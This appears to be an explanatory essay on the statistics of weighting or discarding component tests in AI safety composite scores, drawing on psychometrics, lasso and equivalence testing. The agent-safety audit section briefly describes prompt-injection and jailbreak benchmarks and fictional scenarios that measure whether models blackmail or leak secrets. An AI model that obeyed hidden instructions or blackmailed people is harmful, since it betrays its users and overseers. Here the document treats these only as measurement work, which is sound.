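In the 1970s, psychologists studied how to weight a few test scores to predict outcomes such as a student's grades. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared equal weights with regression weights on several data sets. A fair comparison uses cross-validation, which means fitting the regression to some people and testing its predictions on others.

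| What the predictors forecast | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Regression, fitted to the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The results are correlations with the outcome. In both student samples, regression predicted better than equal weights on the data used to fit it but worse on new students, because some of the apparent fit was due to chance. The sample of 861 patients was large enough to estimate the weights well, and there regression predicted much better than equal weights.

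Dawes also gives a rule of thumb, based on other researchers' simulations and mathematical analysis, that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new data. By that rule, a safety composite of five tests would need 75 to 100 models, more than the 53 models from 31 families that Desai and colleagues assembled. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the break-even point also depends on how well the predictors forecast the outcome and how they correlate with each other. For example, regression predicted the faculty ratings less well than equal weights did, even with 37 students per predictor, or about 18 in the half of the sample used to set the weights.

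Another advantage of equal weights is that they don't require a criterion. Dawes gives the example of an admissions committee that wants to pick students who will flourish in their profession, which nobody can measure until decades later. The committee can still choose three relevant measures, score each so that higher is better, and add them up. He argues that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it in their heads. Most builders of safety composites also lack a criterion they can measure in time.

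Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, made a bolder claim, that equal weights lose little even when the builder knows the correct ones. His proof starts from the fact that, with uncorrelated tests, an error in a coefficient reduces the explained share of the criterion's variance by the square of that error, so an error of 0.1 loses 1 percent of the variance. If the true coefficients of $k$ tests are spread evenly over a range of width 0.5, Wainer calculates that equal coefficients in the middle of the range lose $k/96$ of the variance on average. The correct figure is twice as large, $k/48$, because the average squared distance from the middle of such a range is 1/48. For four tests, the loss is about 8 percent.

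The four-test example covers exactly such a range, from 0.1 to 0.6. With uncorrelated tests, the actual loss from equal weighting is 13 percent of the variance (the best weights explain 62 percent and equal weights explain 49 percent), because tests A and D are at the two ends of the range. Wainer might still call that loss modest, but it might matter to a buyer choosing between two similar models.

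Wainer also expected the loss to shrink when the tests correlate, but this is true only if the regression coefficients keep the same spread. If the validity coefficients stay fixed while the correlations rise, the regression coefficients spread out. In the example, when every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the regression coefficients range from −0.36 to 0.64, twice the width that his theorem allows. The loss then grows to 26 percent of the variance, and equal weights explain only 20 percent. Regression weights estimated from 20 models would have a validity of about 0.6, compared with 0.44 for equal weights, although they would usually give D a negative weight.

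Wainer's procedure begins by discarding predictors of uncertain direction and those that have both a small regression weight and a low correlation with the criterion, so it would be unfair to read him as defending a composite that contains test D. He applies equal weights only to the remaining predictors, which he also asks to correlate positively with one another. If a test has a large negative weight that persists after the builder flips the test's sign and refits, he wants the builder to look for suppression.

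Supporters of equal weights disagreed about whether to use them with large samples. As Wainer reports, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth showed in 1975 that equal weights resist outliers, need no data to estimate and are rarely much worse than regression weights. However, they did not recommend equal weights when a sample was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the true weights are equal. Wainer thought equal weights would do well enough even then. The diagnosis data favour Einhorn and Hogarth, since regression explained 21 percent of the variance (a correlation of 0.46) and equal weights explained 12 percent (0.34).

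Safety tests also satisfy the conditions less often than school grades do. Higher grades should predict higher grades later, but it is less clear that refusing more requests predicts less harm. Desai and colleagues found near-zero or negative correlations among safety benchmarks with the same label. Equal weights can still serve as a convention for such a set, but the theorems and Dawes's results give little reason to expect a valid composite.

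Equal weights also don't settle how much each concern should count. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what mattered, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the psychologists weighted the three equally and found a bullet that all parties accepted. But the ballistics experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were very highly correlated. Both reflected the same physical difference between bullets, so equal weights gave that difference about two thirds of the total. An equally weighted composite of two near-identical jailbreak tests and one privacy test would likewise give jailbreaks about two thirds of the weight.

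### Shrinkage towards equal weights

A builder can use shrinkage to compromise between equal weights and freshly estimated ones. The resulting weights are closer to equal when the panel is small and closer to the estimates when it is large. Laughlin offered a method of this kind during the 1970s debate, in *A bayesian alternative to least squares and equal weighting coefficients in regression*.

Ridge regression is one way to do it. Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty for weights that stray from a chosen target, with a number $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the penalty. If the target is the same value $m$ for every test, the weights are

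$$w = (R + \lambda I)^{-1}(c + \lambda m \mathbf{1})$$

where $I$ is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of 1s. With $\lambda = 0$, these are the regression weights. As $\lambda$ grows, they approach equal weights. For uncorrelated tests, each weight is just an average of the test's own coefficient and the common value, $(c_k + \lambda m)/(1 + \lambda)$.

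Most software sets the target to zero instead. If the tests are uncorrelated, this shrinks every weight by the same factor and leaves the ranking of models unchanged. A strong pull towards zero turns the best weights into validity weights when the tests are correlated. In the example with correlations of 0.5, the composite's validity falls from 0.68 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.63 at $\lambda = 1$ and towards 0.55 for very large values, and D's weight stays negative until $\lambda$ reaches 4.5. This loss occurs when the coefficients are known, but when they are estimated, some shrinkage usually reduces the noise enough to make up for it. Validity weights can thus be seen as regression weights under a very heavy ridge penalty, which explains why they perform better in small panels than one would expect from weights that ignore overlap between tests.

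The builder usually picks $\lambda$ by cross-validation, keeping the value that gives the best predictions of the criterion for models left out of the fitting. Whole families of models should be left out together, because including one member in the fitting data makes the criterion too easy to predict for the others.

Empirical Bayes methods calculate the amount of shrinkage directly, by comparing how much the estimates differ with how much they would differ by chance. Suppose a panel of 20 models happens to give estimates of exactly 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average is 0.35 and their variance is 0.0433. The average squared standard error is 0.0385, so chance alone could produce most of that variance. Only $0.0433 - 0.0385 = 0.0048$ remains for real differences between the tests, which is 11 percent of the total. Each estimate therefore keeps 11 percent of its distance from the average:

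$$0.35 + 0.11 \times (0.60 - 0.35) \approx 0.38$$

With 100 models, the average squared standard error is only 0.0074, and each estimate keeps 83 percent of its distance.

| Test | Estimate | After shrinkage, 20 models | After shrinkage, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The 20-model weights are almost equal, even though A's raw validity estimate is six times D's. Four tests are too few to estimate the spread of true validities with any confidence, so the 11 percent is uncertain. If the squared standard errors exceed the observed variance, the method gives exactly equal weights.

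The calculation extends an older formula by the psychologist Truman Kelley, which pulls an unreliable test score towards the group average. In a University of Groningen paper, Molenaar and Lewis describe the same idea for regression equations estimated separately in comparable groups, and cite several cross-validation studies from the 1970s that found it useful. Someone building a safety score could use the calculation to combine a noisy validity estimate for current frontier models with estimates from earlier generations.

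Shrinkage towards equal weights can raise the weight of a bad test as well as a good one. If D's prompts are badly written, or its judge often mislabels replies, the builder has reason apart from the panel to expect D's validity to be low. The builder should then set a lower target for D than for the other tests, before looking at the estimates.

### Stated weight and actual influence

*Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, explains that a test's weight in a composite is an exchange rate. If one test has twice the weight of another, a gain of half a point on the first offsets the loss of a full point on the second. Readers tend to take a weight of 20 percent to mean that the test accounts for 20 percent of the result, and the paper shows that this can be very wrong.

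To measure influence, they use the correlation ratio

$$S_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[C \mid z_k]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(C)}$$

$S_k$ is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if component $k$ were held fixed. When the component and the composite are linearly related, $S_k$ is their squared correlation. Because correlated components share variance, the values can add up to more than 1, and the team rescales them to sum to 100 percent.

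They applied the measure to two university rankings from 2008. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's ranking, recruiters' opinions had a stated weight of 10 percent but an influence of 24 percent, while the staff-to-student ratio had a weight of 20 percent but an influence of 9 percent. The ranking relied on reputation more than its published weights implied. In the Shanghai ranking, components weighted at 10 percent had about as much influence as those weighted at 20 percent, with all of them between 15 and 19 percent. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators* (2016), also from the Joint Research Centre, uses the same measure on three other indices, including the Financial Secrecy Index, to check whether influence matches the developers' intentions.

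The same thing happens to validity weights in the four-test example.

| Test | Validity weight | Influence, tests uncorrelated | Influence, every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 58% | 32% |
| B | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| C | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| D | 7% | 2% | 18% |

D has even less influence than its weight suggests when the tests are uncorrelated, but more than twice its stated share when they overlap. This is because A, B and C then also measure part of what D measures, and cutting D's weight further would not remove that part from the composite.

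If a developer improves a model's result on D alone by one standard deviation, the composite rises only as much as D's 7 percent weight allows. Explaining why some models in the panel rank above others requires knowing each test's influence. The best weights make each test's influence (its correlation with the composite) proportional to its validity (its correlation with the criterion). D would correlate with that composite at only 0.15, but this requires giving D a negative weight.

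Saltelli and colleagues add that scaling can also make a test's influence differ from its weight, as it does for the saturated datasets in HELM Safety. One way to make weights represent importance is to compare models two at a time instead of adding their scores. In this method, which dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century, the builder gives each test's whole weight to the model that did better on it. Ignoring the size of the gap is a serious drawback for a safety score, because a model that fails narrowly would lose as much as one that fails catastrophically.

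### Weights based on other properties of a test

Because criteria are scarce, some researchers rate benchmarks by properties they can calculate from the test results alone. Someone building a composite score could use these ratings as weights, but they would not be validity weights.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each benchmark a quality score with three parts. The first, weighted 0.3, is how well the benchmark's ranking of models agrees with the rankings from similar benchmarks. The second, also weighted 0.3, is how widely the benchmark spreads the models out. The third, weighted 0.4, is how rarely a smaller model answers a question correctly when a larger model from the same family gets it wrong. The team chose these weights by argument, without an outside criterion. They tried the score on 15 capability benchmarks and 11 models. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition,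 scored 0.79, and SIQA, a test of social common sense, scored 0.40.

The part with the largest weight would be risky to use on safety tests because it assumes that larger models should do better. That makes sense for mathematics, but Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on jailbreak tests. A test that correctly detects such a weakness would get a low quality score. The agreement part is also flawed because, as noted earlier, capability alone can make tests agree. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that rating benchmarks by other benchmarks is partly circular, and use widely adopted reference benchmarks to limit the problem.

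*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks drawn from the technical reports of 117 models. The index combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how many capable models have reported results on it. It weights these components using a formula called CRITIC, which gives more weight to components that vary a lot and correlate little with the others. The resulting weights are nearly equal, at 32.6, 35.7 and 31.6 percent. If CRITIC were applied to the tests in a safety composite, it could give more weight to a test whose scores are pure noise, because noise correlates with nothing.

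Zhu and colleagues checked the index against two groups of benchmarks that they had separately classed as saturated or still in active use at the frontier. The saturated group averaged 0.225 and the active group 0.605. They call this evidence of face validity only, which is fair because the index already includes measures of saturation and adoption. A high score means that a benchmark is still useful for telling models apart. A safety test must do this to have a high validity coefficient in the same panel, but doing it is far from enough.

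Lin and Lin (2026) address the double counting in the Denver example in *Balance of Benchmarks*. They use a language model to turn each benchmark's description into a point in space, and give less weight to benchmarks with many close neighbours. Two identical entries with no other neighbours share the weight that one would have had. They tested the method by adding copies of existing benchmarks to a set of 148 with developer-reported scores and recalculating the rankings. Models moved by an average of 0.63 places with their weights, compared with 1.95 with equal weights.

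However, the weighting made almost no difference to prediction. Lin and Lin tested how well each scheme's overall ranking matched the rankings on held-out benchmarks. The rank correlations for their scheme and for equal weights differed by −0.0016 in one comparison and +0.0022 in the other, and both confidence intervals included zero. Using the full pool of benchmarks instead of a curated set of ten helped much more, raising the correlation by about 0.035 under either scheme. This is close to what Dawes would have expected, though Lin and Lin predicted performance on other benchmarks, mostly capability tests, rather than behaviour in real use.

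## Removing tests that show no significant link

The significance rule either counts a component test in full or removes it, even if the test's estimated validity coefficient is only 0.01 below the cut-off. This works well when data from the model panel usually lead to the right decision about each test, but small panels often lead to the wrong one.

### Which tests pass

The four invented tests have true validity coefficients of 0.6 (A), 0.4 (B), 0.3 (C) and 0.1 (D). With 20 models, an estimated correlation is significant at the 5 percent level only if it is above about 0.44 or below about -0.44. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use to compute confidence intervals for correlations, the positive cut-off is 0.477, and estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{17} = 0.243$. Test A's true value on this scale is 0.693, about 0.9 standard deviations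 above the cut-off, so A passes in roughly 82 percent of panels.

| Test | True validity | Chance of passing, 20 models | Chance of passing, 100 models | Average estimate when it passes, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 82% | over 99% | 0.64 |
| B | 0.4 | 42% | 99% | 0.57 |
| C | 0.3 | 25% | 86% | 0.55 |
| D | 0.1 | 7% | 17% | 0.52 |

If the errors in the four estimates are independent, no test passes in about 7 percent of 20-model panels, and the builder has no composite. Only A passes in a third of panels, which is the most common outcome. The best equally weighted set is A, B and C, with a validity of 0.75 when the tests are uncorrelated, but exactly that set passes in only 8 percent of panels.

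The next table gives the average true validity of the composite under each rule when the tests are uncorrelated. A composite with no tests counts as having zero validity.

| Rule | 20 models | 100 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all four tests | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Estimated validity weights | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Significance rule | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

With 20 models, the significance rule is clearly the worst of the three. A builder who goes back to equal weights whenever no test passes gets 0.62, which is still worse than using equal weights from the start. Most of the loss comes from discarding B and C, useful tests that a small panel can't reliably distinguish from useless ones.

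The rule does better with 100 models than with 1,000 because a larger panel makes even a very weak link significant. With 1,000 models, D passes 89 percent of the time, and with enough models all four tests pass and the composite returns to equal weights. The builder needs to know whether a link is strong enough to improve the composite, but the rule only checks whether it differs from zero.

### Errors in both directions

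A test that fails the significance rule may still have a useful link to the criterion. B fails in 58 percent of 20-model panels, and a test with no link fails in 95 percent. If half of the candidate tests are like B and the other half have no link, about 38 percent of the tests that fail are like B. Failing the rule in a 20-model panel is therefore weak evidence that a test has no link. With 100 models, the share of failing tests that are like B drops to about 1 percent, so failing is strong evidence.

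Researchers often treat a non-significant finding as a sign that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals and estimate that 76 to 85 percent of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake.

Tests that pass appear more valid than they are. With a 20-model panel, C passes only if its estimate is above 0.44, almost one and a half times its true validity, and its estimate averages 0.55 when it passes. The averages for A and D are 0.64 and 0.52, although A is six times as valid, and about one in eight of D's passes comes from an estimate with the wrong sign. The coefficients of tests that pass are therefore a poor basis for weights, and a builder who publishes them will overstate the validity of the composite. An unbiased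 figure requires a second panel of models that were not used to select the tests.

The set of tests kept also changes from panel to panel. Two testers with separate 20-model panels would keep the same tests only about one time in five. A tester with a single panel can get some idea of this instability by resampling. In *Variable selection*, a review for working statisticians, Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018) recommend repeating the whole selection on many random resamples of the data and reporting how often each variable is kept. For a model panel, the resampling should draw whole developer families, as Desai and colleagues did for their intervals. If a test is kept in half of the resamples, the panel doesn't provide enough evidence to decide whether to keep it.

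### The agent-safety audit

Some of these errors appeared in a study of safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads and scores how often the agent resists them. AgentHarm assigns 44 harmful multi-step tasks, and a model scores higher the less of them it completes. AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it, too few to analyse.

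Among the team's first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, which suggested a trade-off (rank correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated. The 18-model correlation isn't stable either, since leaving out one developer's models at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39.

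With a significance test, no one would have announced the trade-off, because a correlation across seven models must be at least about 0.75 in size to be significant. The test couldn't have established that there was no trade-off, because that required more models. More test items would hardly have helped, since scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm were already very consistent when the team compared one half of each benchmark's items with the other.

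Wang and colleagues also compared the three benchmarks with three outside measures: success on 40 customer-service tasks, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how well it resisted 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak prompts. The table gives rank correlations, adjusted for general capability, on panels of 19 to 21 models.

| Benchmark | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
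|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the +0.72 correlation, from 19 models, is significant (p = 0.0005). The other eight p-values are all 0.11 or higher. A builder who applied the significance rule would keep only AgentHarm if the criterion were jailbreak resistance, and would drop all three benchmarks if it were blackmail and leaks.

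The study was too small to justify those removals. With 18 models, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35 percent chance of detecting one of 0.4. The 95 percent interval for the correlation between R-Judge and blackmail runs from −0.16 to +0.74, so R-Judge could be useless or better than test A. When the team extended this comparison to 25 models, the estimate fell to +0.23.

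AgentHarm passed against a similar criterion, the jailbreak test. Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI models as graders. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the +0.72 as evidence that two tests of the same behaviour agree, not as evidence of general safety. Resampling whole developers gives an interval from +0.17 to +0.97, but the interval includes zero if the two models without a valid AgentHarm result are assumed to be very safe. A significance rule tends to favour tests that share content or a scoring method with the criterion, so if the criterion is narrow, the rule can remove good tests of other behaviours.

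The audit has other limits. The team ran each benchmark only once on each model, planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and used no outside measure that records harm in real use. Wang and colleagues tested whether one benchmark's score can replace another's when a developer chooses a model, but they did not test composites.

### When removal improves the score

A weak test does real damage to an equally weighted composite. Suppose a composite has $k$ uncorrelated tests with an average validity of $\bar{c}$. Adding another uncorrelated test raises the composite's validity only if the new test's own validity exceeds

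$$\bar{c}\,k\left(\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{k}} - 1\right)$$

Adding a test to an equally weighted composite of uncorrelated tests improves the composite's validity only if the new test's validity is above a threshold, which is a little under half the average validity of the existing tests. For A, B and C the threshold is 0.20, so adding D, with a validity of 0.1, lowers the composite's validity from 0.75 to 0.70. Validity weights avoid most of this loss because they give D so little weight. If the true coefficients are known and the tests are uncorrelated, adding D with its validity weight raises the composite's validity slightly.

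The damage grows with the number of weak tests. If a builder starts with tests A, B and C and adds ten uncorrelated tests that have no validity, equal weights give a composite validity of only 0.36. The significance rule gives a little over 0.5 even with 20 models, because it removes nearly all the worthless tests. Estimated validity weights give about 0.55. Removal is therefore more useful to a builder who started with a long list of benchmarks chosen because they were available than to one who chose a few tests with care.

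Overlap between tests further strengthens the case for removing weak ones. When every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, A alone has a validity of 0.60, higher than a composite of all four tests with either validity weights or equal weights. D would now need a validity of 0.38 to improve an equally weighted composite of A, B and C. With 20 models, the significance rule averages a validity of about 0.48, so here it beats equal weights, at 0.44, but it removes every test in about 14 percent of panels. A builder who knew that A was the best test would use it alone, but B ranks above A in about one in seven 20-model panels.

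This argument requires the tests to overlap in what they measure, and safety tests with the same label often don't. Desai and colleagues checked this using both individual test items and total scores. For capability benchmarks with a common label, one shared trait predicted the models' responses about as well as a separate trait for each benchmark, but for safety benchmarks, separate traits did comparatively better.

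Removing a test also has advantages that a validity coefficient doesn't measure. A shorter list costs less to run and is easier to explain. A published weight of 7 percent for D suggests that D's link was measured precisely enough to distinguish 7 percent from 0 or 15, but a panel of 20 models is too small for that. Leaving D out of the sum avoids that claim, as long as the builder doesn't instead claim that D measures nothing relevant, which is equally unsupported.

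### Alternatives to the hard cut-off

Statisticians have studied rules like this one for decades, mostly as a way to choose which patient characteristics to include in a regression in medical research. They call it univariable selection because it checks each predictor against the outcome on its own. Heinze and colleagues say it is one of the most popular approaches in many fields, but they generally advise against it. Dunkler and colleagues (2014), in *Augmented Backward Elimination*, find no statistical justification for it. In the simulations of *Statistical model building*, univariable selection tended to miss a real predictor that another method, backward elimination, detected. The review *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* notes that such screening can drop a factor that, by chance, does not predict outcomes in one sample of patients. It recommends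 keeping risk factors that are clinically credible and well established in earlier research.

Backward elimination starts with a regression on all the predictors, removes the least significant one, refits, and repeats until every remaining predictor is significant. It accounts for overlap between tests, but it can give awkward results for a safety score. In the example with correlated tests, C has a regression weight of 0.04 and D has a weight of −0.36. Backward elimination would usually remove C first, even though C is three times as valid as D. It might also keep D with a negative weight, so a builder would have to forbid negative weights before using it.

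The number of models matters for every method of removing tests. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* (Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier review's recommendations, which depend on the number of observations per candidate predictor (here, models per test).

| Observations per candidate | Recommendation | Size of panel for four tests |
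|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Generally no selection based on the data | up to 40 models |
| More than 10, up to 25 | Expect unstable selection and inflated effects; use the lasso or shrink the estimates; if using backward elimination, a cut-off of about p = 0.157 | 41 to 100 models |
| More than 25 | A stricter cut-off such as p = 0.05 may work, but selection of weak predictors can still be unstable | over 100 models |

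The count includes every candidate predictor. Heinze and colleagues note that researchers often mistakenly count only the predictors that remain after selection. The recommendations are expert advice based partly on a small simulation, and Ullmann and colleagues published a protocol for testing them with a larger one.

The milder cut-off of p = 0.157 helps in the four-test example. With uncorrelated tests and 20 models, a test needs a correlation above only about 0.33 to pass. B then passes 63 percent of the time, and the composite's average validity rises from 0.57 to 0.65, still below the 0.70 from equal weights.

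Econometricians study a related procedure called a pre-test estimator, which uses the estimated coefficient if it is significant and zero if it isn't. The lasso replaces this jump with a gradual change. It chooses the weights that minimise half the mean squared prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_k |w_k|$. For uncorrelated standardised tests, this subtracts $\lambda$ from each positive estimate and sets the weight to zero if the estimate is smaller than $\lambda$:

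$$w_k = \max(r_k - \lambda,\ 0)$$

With estimates of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A test whose estimate is just above $\lambda$ gets a weight just above zero, so small changes in the panel cause only small changes in the composite. Under the significance rule, a small change in the panel could move the same test from no weight to a third of the total.

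The following table compares each method's average squared error in estimating a validity coefficient. The true coefficient and the errors are in units of standard errors, and the lasso's $\lambda$ equals one standard error.

| True coefficient | Always keep the estimate | Always use zero | Pre-test at 5 percent | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
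| 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 16 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pre-test estimator does well for a worthless test and for a very strong one, but it performs worst when the true coefficient is around two standard errors from zero. With 20 models, the true coefficients of A, B, C and D are 4.1, 2.1, 1.4 and 0.4 standard errors from zero, so B is almost exactly at the estimator's worst point. The lasso does better for B, C and D but underestimates A. Underestimating all the surviving coefficients in the same proportion would not harm a composite, but the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each, which changes the ratios between the weights.

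The lasso can also handle overlapping tests. If every pair correlates at 0.5 and the true coefficients are known, any $\lambda$ from 0.2 up to 0.6 keeps only test A, a result the significance rule reaches only by luck. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.14, D gets a negative weight, so the builder again has to forbid negative weights.

The builder has to choose $\lambda$ from the same small panel, usually by cross-validation. In the simulations of *What is in the model?* (2025), the share of selected predictors that were irrelevant fell as samples grew for every method except the cross-validated lasso. It approached zero when the researchers chose $\lambda$ with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra predictors more heavily in larger samples. Cross-validation is reasonable for predicting the criterion, but a test's selection is then weak evidence that the test is valid. *Exact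 post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) shows how to calculate confidence intervals that account for the selection. Heinze and colleagues warn that such intervals can be wider than those from a regression that includes every candidate predictor.

Another option is to average the keep-or-remove decision over many resamples, so that a test that survives in 42 percent of them gets about half the weight of one that survives in 82 percent. If the four uncorrelated tests were weighted by how often each passes in 20-model panels, the composite's validity would be 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.79. Resampling a real panel can't reproduce those rates exactly, because the resamples repeat the panel's own errors. Averaging still removes much of the instability, because it replaces a yes-or-no rule with graded weights.

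### Reasons to remove a test that don't depend on significance

A test's scoring can be bad enough to disqualify it before anyone collects a criterion. R-Judge's official score is F1, a measure that combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often it is right when it labels a record unsafe. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

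In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though they could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97 percent of the harmless records but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

The builder can repair the test by changing how it is scored, because the records are not at fault. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives a model that labels every record unsafe a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. The choice of score also affects how valid the test appears. Across the same 18 models, R-Judge's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.41 when the team scored only the safe records and −0.46 when it scored only the unsafe ones. Neither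 correlation was significant, but a builder who chose the score after seeing them could make R-Judge look useful or harmful.

Invalid replies can also make a test's score unreliable. One small Llama model gave usable output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items. Its score for resisting hidden instructions is 12 percent if every unusable reply counts as a successful attack and 74 percent if every one counts as safe. AgentHarm has a related weakness, because it gives an agent credit for safety when the agent tries to carry out a harmful task and fails. A builder who can't correct such a score has good reason to leave the test out, however strongly it correlates with the criterion.

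Saturated tests, like those in HELM Safety, can't help rank models, but they too may be repairable. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Averaging over three prompts left no model with a perfect score, and the correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72. If nobody can make a test harder, the builder can drop it from the ranking and still use it to catch a model that fails.

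A negative link to safe behavior is a stronger reason to remove a test than a weak link. If models that score higher on a test reliably behave worse in real use, a positive weight makes the composite worse, and a negative weight would reward models for failing the test. The builder should first check for a simple error, such as an attack success rate that nobody reversed so that higher means safer. Removal also requires firm evidence. With 20 models, the estimated correlation would have to be below −0.44 for the 95 percent interval to exclude zero, and a few tests in a long list may reach that by chance.

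Finally, a builder can remove a test because the data rule out any link strong enough to be useful. This requires an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the procedure for psychologists. The researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data are incompatible with an effect of that size or larger. Someone building a safety score usually needs only the upper bound, because a test with a negative link is no more useful than one with no link. For an estimate $r$ from $n$ models and a smallest useful validity of $r_U$, the calculation is

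$$Z = \left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r_U}{1-r_U}\right)\sqrt{n-3}$$

If $Z$ is below −1.645, the builder can reject the hypothesis of a useful link at the 5 percent level. This is the same as checking that the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval is below $r_U$. In the four-test example with uncorrelated tests, 0.20 is a natural choice for $r_U$, because adding a test with a weaker link would lower the validity of the equally weighted composite of A, B and C.

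| Estimate | Models | 90% interval | Significance rule | Equivalence test, bound 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20 | 0.09 to 0.71 | keep | no reason to remove |
| 0.30 | 20 | −0.09 to 0.61 | remove | undecided |
| 0.00 | 100 | −0.17 to 0.17 | remove | remove |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.05 to 0.15 | keep | remove |

The two procedures give different results in the second and fourth rows. The significance rule removes the test in the second row, which may be very good, and keeps the test in the fourth, whose link is real but too weak to help.

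The drawback is that the equivalence test needs many models. With 20 models, the estimated validity must be below about −0.19 to rule out a true validity of 0.20. If a test has no link, a builder needs about 150 independent models for an 80 percent chance of ruling out 0.20. For D, whose true validity is 0.1, the number is about 590. The result will therefore be "undecided" for most safety panels, and the equivalence test will rarely justify a removal.

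A builder could reach a decision on more tests by choosing a higher bound. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a bound use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. That would be a bad choice for the 18-model panel in the agent-safety audit, because it would set the bound at about 0.62 and treat a validity of 0.5 as negligible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend setting the bound by its practical consequences and openly stating the reasons for it. The builder of a composite can calculate those consequences from the validity and overlap of the other tests, and can publish the bound before estimating any coefficients.

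## What happened in other fields that weighted or removed weak components

Geneticists, economists, risk analysts, hospital regulators and reviewers of clinical trials have all combined components of doubtful value into one number. Some had far more data than anyone building an AI safety composite has, while others had no criterion to check their components against.

### Genetic risk scores

A polygenic score estimates a person's risk of disease by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, which are places in the genome where people commonly differ. The variants are the components and a diagnosis is the criterion. A variant's weight comes from a study that compares how common it is among people with and without the disease. Because geneticists check around a million variants at once, they usually call a variant significant only if its p-value is below 0.00000005.

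The International Schizophrenia Consortium (2009), in *Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia*, compared 3,322 people who had schizophrenia with 3,587 who didn't. Only one region of the genome passed the strict significance threshold, and only barely. A score limited to that region would have contained almost nothing, so the consortium tried much looser cut-offs. It narrowed its data to 74,062 nearly independent variants, estimated their weights from the 3,818 men in the sample, and used the weights to predict diagnoses among the 3,091 women. Prediction improved as the cut-off loosened. At p < 0.5, the score contained 37,655 variants and explained about 3 percent of the variance in the women's diagnoses.

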